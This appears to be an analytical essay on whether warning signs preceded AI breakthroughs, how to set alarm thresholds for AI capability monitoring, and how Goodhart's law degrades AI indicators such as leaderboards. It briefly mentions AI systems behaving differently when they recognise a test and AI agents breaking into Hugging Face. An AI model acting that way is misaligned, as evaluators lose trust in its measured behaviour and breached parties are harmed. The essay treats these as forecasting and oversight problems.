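- **Future tools make hard things easy.** Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years before.
- **Confident claims that AGI is distant do not come from a model of progress.** Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers for the least impressive thing AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, only two ventured an answer.

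One of those two panellists said that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The prediction only narrowly held up, as AI passed 80% in 2019. Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which some AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others, who were asked about every *task* instead, gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

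Yudkowsky concludes that people can explain away any milestone. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the win showed partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for computers than people had thought.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but doubts that anyone needs an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. People became worried about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering without any single decisive event. A few spoke up first, which made it less embarrassing for others to join them. Grace adds that people build alarms rather than find them. For example, an engineer chooses how much smoke sets off a smoke detector.

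A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a forum copy of Grace's essay, replied that the original worry remains, because if alarms do not occur naturally and nobody has built one for AI, there is still no alarm.

### Who was right?

Since 2023, events have supported Yudkowsky's view of the evidence and Grace's view of how people respond to it. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was near. AI passed all three without people agreeing that it was. Even test scores can be disputed. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 drops to 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software.

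The premise about leading knowledge has held up well. Mowshowitz's *AI 185 preference cascade* (2026) reports that an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid flow, less than two weeks after OpenAI began training it. Outsiders could not have predicted this from published work. The premise about missing models of progress is weaker than it was in 2017, because hundreds of forecasters now publish probabilities with dates attached. These forecasts have often been too cautious, however.

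Yudkowsky was least successful in predicting when open concern would become respectable. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew widespread attention to AI safety. Mowshowitz describes a "preference cascade", in which people began to say openly what they had kept to themselves. Later that month, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who warned that AI might start to improve itself so quickly that "the window for action may close" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They also called this far from certain. These events resemble Grace's gradual escalation, in which people matter more than any technical result.

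Concern about AI has not led to agreement. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that experts questioned the proposed slowdown and that China called it a Cold War tactic. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, says society is mostly not waking up but expresses hope that the incident might change that. Yudkowsky also allowed that people might become openly worried shortly before AGI arrived, so nobody can fully judge his prediction yet.

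### Image recognition: traffic signs came first

A fairer way to judge past signs is to read only what people could have read at the time. In October 2012 a University of Toronto neural network, later known as AlexNet, won a contest to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

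Fourteen months earlier, Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Switzerland had won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. They ran their neural networks on graphics chips, as the Toronto team would, and made half as many errors as people did. They had also won a contest to recognise handwritten Chinese characters. Anyone who followed these contests could see that the method worked very well.

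It was much less clear that the method would work on ordinary photographs. The traffic-sign contest had only 43 kinds of sign, already cropped from their surroundings. Neural networks had been good at reading handwritten digits since the 1990s without becoming the standard method in the rest of computer vision, so a sceptic could reasonably expect another narrow success.

A more famous sign was partly misleading. In June 2012 newspapers reported that a Google network had learned to recognise cats from 10 million unlabelled video stills, using 16,000 processor cores. AlexNet used labelled photographs and two graphics chips, but readers of those reports could easily have concluded that the future lay in unlabelled images and huge clusters of ordinary processors.

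Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, drew the right conclusion early enough to win. Much of the evidence for how confident they were comes from interviews they gave years later, which hindsight may have coloured.

### Go: a lull before the breakthrough

In May 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, when a machine would beat a top professional. He guessed about ten years. That December, Chris Maddison, Sutskever and two colleagues described a neural network that correctly predicted 55% of expert players' moves. Without looking ahead, it beat the established program GNU Go in 97% of games.

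Ten months later, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. All four researchers behind the December 2014 paper worked on AlphaGo, so the people with the strongest sign were also acting on it. An outsider who read the paper would have had up to 15 months' notice before the Lee match. Lee expected to win easily after studying AlphaGo's games against Fan, but those games were months out of date by then.

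The misleading sign in this case was a lack of progress. In 2008 a Go program beat a professional with a head start of nine stones, and by March 2012 another could win with four. Two years later, the best programs still needed four, which made Coulom's guess look sensible. A straight line through the 2008 and 2012 results would have reached even games in early 2015, which is close to the truth. But someone who drew it would have been right partly by luck, because the search methods behind the early gains had stalled and the later gains came from neural networks.

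A strong move-predicting network didn't guarantee success either. Facebook built a Go program around similar networks in 2015, and it reached only the level of a strong amateur.

### Language models: a curve that anyone could read

The clearest public sign of the four cases came in January 2020. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its developer adds computing power:

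loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a fall of about 11%. Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, the company's largest language model until then. GPT-3's loss was close to what the curve predicted.

That May the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that further scaling could produce much more general abilities and that most of the field was ignoring this. ChatGPT came out 34 months after the scaling paper, so anyone who accepted the underlying theory had ample warning, but many people did not accept it. Years later, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely to lead to AGI.

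Even people who trusted the curve could not use it to predict particular abilities. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores for June 2022. The median forecast for MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%.

Parameter counts were a poor substitute for loss as a measure of progress. In 2021 Google and a Beijing laboratory each announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3, but neither brought a comparable leap in ability. In 2022 DeepMind found that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one with 530 billion if it trained on enough text. This finding left the scaling paper's main claim intact but contradicted its advice on how to divide computing between bigger models and more text.

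### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but test scores can rise unexpectedly. This difference led to a debate about *emergent abilities*, a term Jason Wei and colleagues introduced for language models in 2022 to describe abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On arithmetic problems, models got almost nothing right until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. If important abilities appear this way, a forecaster who extrapolates from small models will miss them.

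Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten fragments and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each fragment right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each fragment right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
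|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability had appeared suddenly somewhere after 80%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its progress looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

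The scoring method explains the shape of many curves, but the surprise can still matter. An accountant can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the sudden gain in usefulness is real. Scoring also doesn't seem to explain every threshold. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on some benchmarks until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring.

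Researchers have had some success in predicting such jumps. OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's coding performance from models that used as little as a thousandth of the computing. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They could then sometimes predict when it would appear in models without the extra training that used up to four times as much computing. The computing used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024, so at that rate the method would give a little under a year's notice.

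Methods for forecasting AI abilities are not yet dependable. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 that performance on specific tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined. Forecasters also need an existing test for an ability, so these methods cannot predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Mathematics: from 6% to 98% in 14 months

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, two accurate accounts of OpenAI's o4-mini were in circulation. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* focused on the speed of progress, reporting that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems in the easier tiers, where earlier models had managed less than 2%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling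 with advanced mathematics*, focused on the model's current level, stressing that it had solved only 6.3% of Tier 4.

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last score, 97.6%, is for a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the score means that 40 of the 41 private problems were solved.

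People had good reasons to discount the early scores. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI claimed 32% for its o3-mini model on the original benchmark, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Crouse, in *OpenAI’s o3*, describes a similar discrepancy for a larger model. OpenAI might have used better software, more computing or a different set of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive also announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

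The results are evidence against another suspicion, that OpenAI's models had seen the answers. People suspected this because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the newer model solved 55% of the hidden problems and 25% of the others. Someone who checked these figures could have dismissed one of the main reasons for ignoring the trend.

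The best precursor was probably progress on easier mathematics. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* noted in 2025 that language models had gone from solving only the easiest of a set of school competition problems to scoring 88% in a year. A reader who expected the same progress on Tier 4 would have predicted near-mastery by the summer of 2026, which was almost exactly right.

Forecasters with money or reputation at stake mostly did not expect an AI model to score 90% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave this a 4% chance, and their median forecast was about 68%. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% four months later.

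The trend was less obvious to the traders than it looks now. A straight line through the scores of July 2025 and March 2026 reaches about 77% by the end of December 2026. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, like the one Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, reaches about 90%. The S-shaped curve looks like the natural choice now partly because everyone knows the final score, so only forecasters who chose it in March deserve credit for it.

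### A fair test

Anyone who claims that the signs were there should be able to point to a document from before the event and a rule that would have turned it into a forecast. They should then test the rule on every similar document from the same period, including those that weren't followed by a breakthrough. For image recognition, the rule might be "expect a new method to take over the field once it beats people in an image contest". Testing it would mean listing all such victories in the preceding decade and counting how many were followed by a takeover, which nobody appears to have done.

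Fischhoff's experiments suggest how to judge cases where no rule existed. Researchers could mix documents that preceded breakthroughs with equally impressive ones that did not, remove any mention of what happened next, and ask readers which ones they would act on. Few AI researchers can set aside what they know about AlexNet, but a language model trained only on text from before 2012 could read the documents instead, provided no later text had slipped into its training data.

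Suppose the readers pick out six of ten documents that preceded breakthroughs and two of ten that did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the signs were there. But if one impressive result in 20 leads to a breakthrough, a result described in a document the readers pick out has only about a 14% chance of doing so. A forecaster who saw that document and kept working on something else may not have made a mistake.

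The sign also has to appear early enough to be useful, and it has to support the claim people make about it. The 2020 scaling curve does best on these points because the paper gave a formula along with the data, and the formula was tested on GPT-3 within months. But the curve predicted only that loss would keep falling, and people who say it predicted ChatGPT are adding something they learned in 2022.

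## How many false alarms should AI monitoring accept?

A sign with a 14% chance of leading to a breakthrough may not justify changing careers, but a government might well want to know about it. Anyone who runs a monitoring system has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system raises an alarm. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1940s and 1950s, is the standard way to work out the consequences of that choice.

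### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a monitoring team combines several AI indicators into one score each quarter. In quiet quarters, the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In quarters with a dangerous jump in capability, they follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2.56. The curves overlap, so a score of 1.5 could come from either. The team can choose only the alarm threshold, which determines both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that a dangerous jump happens in 2% of quarters.

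| Score that sets off an alarm | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 31% | 6% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 1.65 | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| 2.53 | 51% | 0.6% | 65% |

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the team along the curve. To get more hits without more false alarms, the team needs better evidence, which raises the whole curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.96 for this invented monitor. The credit gap did much worse in real time, so a real AI monitor would probably face harsher trade-offs than this one.

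American tornado forecasters have recently accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. They raised their threshold for issuing a warning while their skill stayed the same, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) notes that since 2012 the share of false warnings has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes detected and the lead time.

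### Why most alarms will be false

The monitor in the second row of the table has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 dangerous jumps, and the monitor would catch 18. It would also raise 98 false alarms in the 980 quiet quarters. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be real.

Such a monitor is still very useful, because an alarm raises the estimated probability of a dangerous jump from 2% to 16%, and silence lowers it to 0.2%. But its public record could look terrible. Over ten years the team should expect about four false alarms, and there is a 45% chance that no jump happens in that time. A critic could then truthfully say that every alarm had been false, even though the monitor was working as designed.

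### When is it worth acting?

Economists who minimise the noise-to-signal ratio choose a threshold without asking what each kind of error costs. Weather forecasters have a simple rule that does ask. If a precaution costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L*, and the probability of the event is *p*, the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a dangerous jump would cause $10 billion of damage if nobody responded. An extra round of testing costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of the damage, because the developer could fix some of the flaws it found. Stopping the release would cost a further $3 billion and prevent the other $9 billion. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a dangerous jump is above 5%, and stopping the release is worthwhile if it is above 33%.

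An alarm that puts the probability of danger at 16% justifies testing the model but not stopping its release. Suppose the tests detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, with errors unrelated to the monitor's. A bad result would raise the probability to 60%, and the developer should stop the release. A good result would lower it to 4%, and the developer could end the alert. Graded alerts allow this by giving each response its own threshold. A single all-or-nothing alarm would force the developer either to stop releases on weak evidence or to ignore evidence that justifies a test.

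The rule also determines how many false alarms to accept. In this example, the probability reaches 5% at a score of about 1.65 and 33% at about 2.53. With those thresholds, the developer would run a needless round of tests about once every five years and stop a harmless release about once every 45 years.

These figures depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the damage were $100 billion and each response prevented the same share of it, the threshold for testing would fall to 0.5%. That is below the 2% base rate, so the developer should run the extra tests every quarter, even without an alarm. The threshold for stopping would fall to about 3%. Two people who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore disagree about whether a company should delay a model, because they expect different amounts of damage.

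### Do people stop listening?

The simple rule treats each alarm separately, but a false alarm today may weaken the response to a real one later, as may have happened in Israel after the mobilisation of May 1973. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They tended to show less fear the second time.

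James Bliss and colleagues later measured people's responses to alarms directly, rather than their fear. For *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, they gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real.

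This is a poor strategy under the cost-loss rule, which is to act on either all alarms of a given reliability or none. If officials treated the AI monitor this way, they would act on 16% of its alarms, and its effective hit rate would fall from 90% to 14%. Letting them check the evidence behind the alarms could help, since people who could do so in other laboratory work ignored far fewer alarms.

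Evidence from real disasters is less consistent. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. (This share is the *false-alarm ratio*, not the false-alarm rate.) In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared the ratio with deaths and injuries since 1986. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people, other things being equal. But they had no data on who took shelter, so they could only infer that people had ignored the warnings.

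Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people what they had done in 17 recent weather events, mostly tornadoes. A ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 40% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. But people's own impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds thought false alarms were very rare, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People probably wouldn't tire of false alarms they hadn't noticed, so the counties may have differed in some other way.

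Lim and colleagues found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The local false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take it. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific event within weeks, when memories are more reliable, but only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part. Trainor and colleagues also note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found no cry-wolf effect.

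Some of the best evidence that people respond less to alerts over time comes from the war in Ukraine. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used data from 17 million devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first, but less so as the war went on. An earlier version of the paper, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that responding to alerts prevented 35–45% of civilian casualties, and that 8–15% of the later casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. The decline was greatest after long periods of emergency and was not explained by the reliability of the alerts, which suggests that people can tire of even accurate ones.

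Fatigue therefore belongs in the calculation as a cost, but the evidence doesn't support the common belief that a few false alarms ruin a warning system. If a false alarm does damage *F* to later responses, the rule becomes

*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*)

If *F* is $1 billion, the threshold for stopping a release rises from 33% to 40%. The threshold for testing stays at 5% if the developer tests without announcing it, because nobody outside the company learns of the alarm.

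### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, and withheld the full version because people might misuse it, for example to produce fake news. It then released larger and larger versions over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the gaps between versions gave researchers time to study the risks. Some researchers thought this wise and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

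When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the public had not yet had access to the full model and OpenAI admitted it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that GPT-2 could be misused, by adapting it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

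Still, GPT-2 caused no known disaster after its full release, so a forecast of one would have been wrong. OpenAI had mainly claimed that misuse was possible and that a delay would be useful. Under the cost-loss rule, the delay was easy to justify in February, since holding back a research model for a few months did little harm. It was harder to justify by the autumn. Readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, and other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule partly to provide a test case for future releases. The last few months of the delay were therefore more a rehearsal than a response to danger, though much of the public remembers only the warning about misuse.

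### Safeguards that might not have been needed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, without having established that the model needed them. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that in the company's tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons (reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic's policy required the protections if a model crossed a danger threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. The second condition deliberately allows false alarms to reduce misses.

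The response had fairly small downsides. Anthropic still sold Opus 4, but added filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. The filters used some extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

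Nobody can yet classify this case as a hit or a false alarm, because a lack of attacks could mean the model was harmless, the filters worked or nobody tried. Even if Opus 4 didn't need the protections, they were useful because Anthropic could find their faults before a more dangerous model arrived. Anthropic also released later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, under the same standard.

### Have repeated warnings cost credibility?

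Many people think AI companies and safety advocates have cried wolf. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, lists years of warnings about lost jobs, loss of control and extinction, and claims that none has come true. Jones argues that people no longer know what to believe and suspect companies of distracting them from everyday harms such as copyright theft. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) adds that warning of extinction advertises the product's power. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger.

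The usual reply is that the absence of a disaster doesn't show that a precaution was a mistake, just as a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down hasn't wasted money on insurance. One of Jones's own examples is an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. That estimate cannot be proved wrong by October 2026, and even humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't refute it, because it implies a 90% chance of survival.

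This reply works for one warning but gets weaker as warnings accumulate. If someone gives 20 separate dangers a 10% chance each and those estimates are right, there is only about a 12% chance that none of them happens. If none does, readers should trust the next estimate somewhat less. They can only judge a record this way if the warnings included probabilities and dates, which many AI warnings lack.

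In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, posted that Anthropic was "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the AI safety lobby was angry about losing influence and credibility (Fortune, 2025). These remarks are weak evidence of warning fatigue, because both men wanted less regulation and might have said the same if there had been few warnings.

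About six months later the same administration acted on a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so it didn't have to trust the company in order to take the danger seriously.

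Anthropic's evidence was also much more specific than OpenAI's in 2019. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two from the previous model. Anthropic later put the model on general sale with added safeguards, and Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls this a repeat of the GPT-2 routine. But Anthropic had said in April that it planned a wider release once it had developed safeguards, so the release alone doesn't show that the warning was false.

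Software maintainers had perhaps the best reason to start ignoring alarms. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, told an interviewer that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong and "kind of funny". Good ones began to arrive in early 2026, and he changed his mind within about a month. He noticed the real ones despite months of false alarms, probably because he and his colleagues could check each report against the code.

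## What happens when an indicator becomes a target?

An indicator with a good record can get worse once people start to rely on it, because AI developers can respond to a threshold. Customers, investors and governments treat developers differently depending on how their models score. Tornado forecasters don't have this problem, since raising a warning threshold doesn't change a tornado's course.

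### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known version of this problem comes from British monetary policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that in 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for abolishing direct limits on lending, since it could apparently control the money supply through interest rates alone. Once the limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher interest, and some borrowers could profit by borrowing money and depositing it. The Bank's preferred measure of money grew far faster than the relationship predicted, while a narrower measure remained predictable.

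Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the measure the central bank had chosen broke down worst. At a 1975 conference, he jokingly called this "Goodhart's law", meaning that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Luck probably explains part of why measures became less reliable once central banks targeted them. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own short account, central banks tended to pick the measure with the most stable record so far, and some of those records must have been flukes. But if luck were the whole explanation, the chosen measures would have become only about as unreliable as the others.

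The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with corruption. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, American police departments wanted to raise the share of crimes they solved, so burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. In another, teaching contractors in Texarkana earned more if their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught them the answers to questions on the final test.

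The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. Past data showed low unemployment alongside high inflation. But a government that kept inflation high on purpose could not count on low unemployment, because workers and firms would come to expect rising prices. Nobody in this example cheats or tries to move a statistic, whereas Campbell's examples all involve somebody with a stake in the number. Goodhart's law covers both situations, but Goodhart admits that it began as an observation with no deeper theory behind it.

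### Four ways for an AI indicator to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, anyone who picks the highest score also picks good luck. Take METR's time horizon, and suppose that this year's models have true horizons averaging four hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, a model's expected lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by

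1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

A record-holder measured at 2.5 doublings above the average, or about 23 hours, therefore has an expected true value two doublings above the average, or 16 hours. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. The correction is harder if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest scores can then correspond to lower true values.

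*Extremal* Goodhart happens when people push an indicator beyond the range where it worked. For example, larger language models were generally better up to GPT-3, but the trillion-parameter models of 2021 brought no comparable improvement.

In *causal* Goodhart, somebody raises the indicator without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. OpenAI's count of agent workdays per human workday could fail in the same way. Researchers run more agents when agents are useful, but a manager who ordered everyone to run more would raise the count without speeding up research.

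*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people with their own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the closest to Campbell's law. Leaderboards are the clearest AI example, because a high rank brings a developer publicity.

### A model tuned for voters

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena calculates the scores from these votes, and a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time.

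When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (announcement reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*). Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). But the downloadable model was a different version. It did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o, according to AiNews. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised its Arena entry to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes that entry's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

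It is debatable whether Meta cheated. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that Meta labelled its entry experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But a forecaster who treated the rank as evidence about the released model would have been badly misled.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a more general problem in data on two million Arena votes and 243 models. LMArena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

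To see how much luck mattered, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 identical entries would on average score two standard deviations too high, or about 22 points. Fresh votes after release would remove that advantage, but not the advantage a developer can gain by picking the version whose style voters like best. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

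The total gain from private testing is uncertain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulations. In one place the gain is about 100 points for ten versions, and in another it is 50 points for 20 versions.

Developers also get data from the Arena. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so it mostly got better at pleasing Arena voters. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena disputed some of their claims. But anyone with a model to enter could repeat the duplicate test.

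### Tests that leak into training

A model's training data may include questions from a published benchmark. This *contamination* can raise scores even if no developer intends it. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 had to fill in a missing answer option in questions from MMLU, the test of expert knowledge, and succeeded 57% of the time. This suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because a knowledgeable model could guess some of the options.

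A stronger test is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores barely dropped. Contamination therefore seems to have distorted comparisons between models more than it exaggerated the progress of the leading ones. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

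### Just below the line

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed of its best chips but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. An analyst who counted only exports of restricted chips would have recorded a steep fall while China kept buying very capable hardware.

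The government dropped the data-exchange condition a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but it reads its memory roughly a fifth faster, which helps when running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia obeyed the law throughout, but each rule changed the product that the government was trying to measure.

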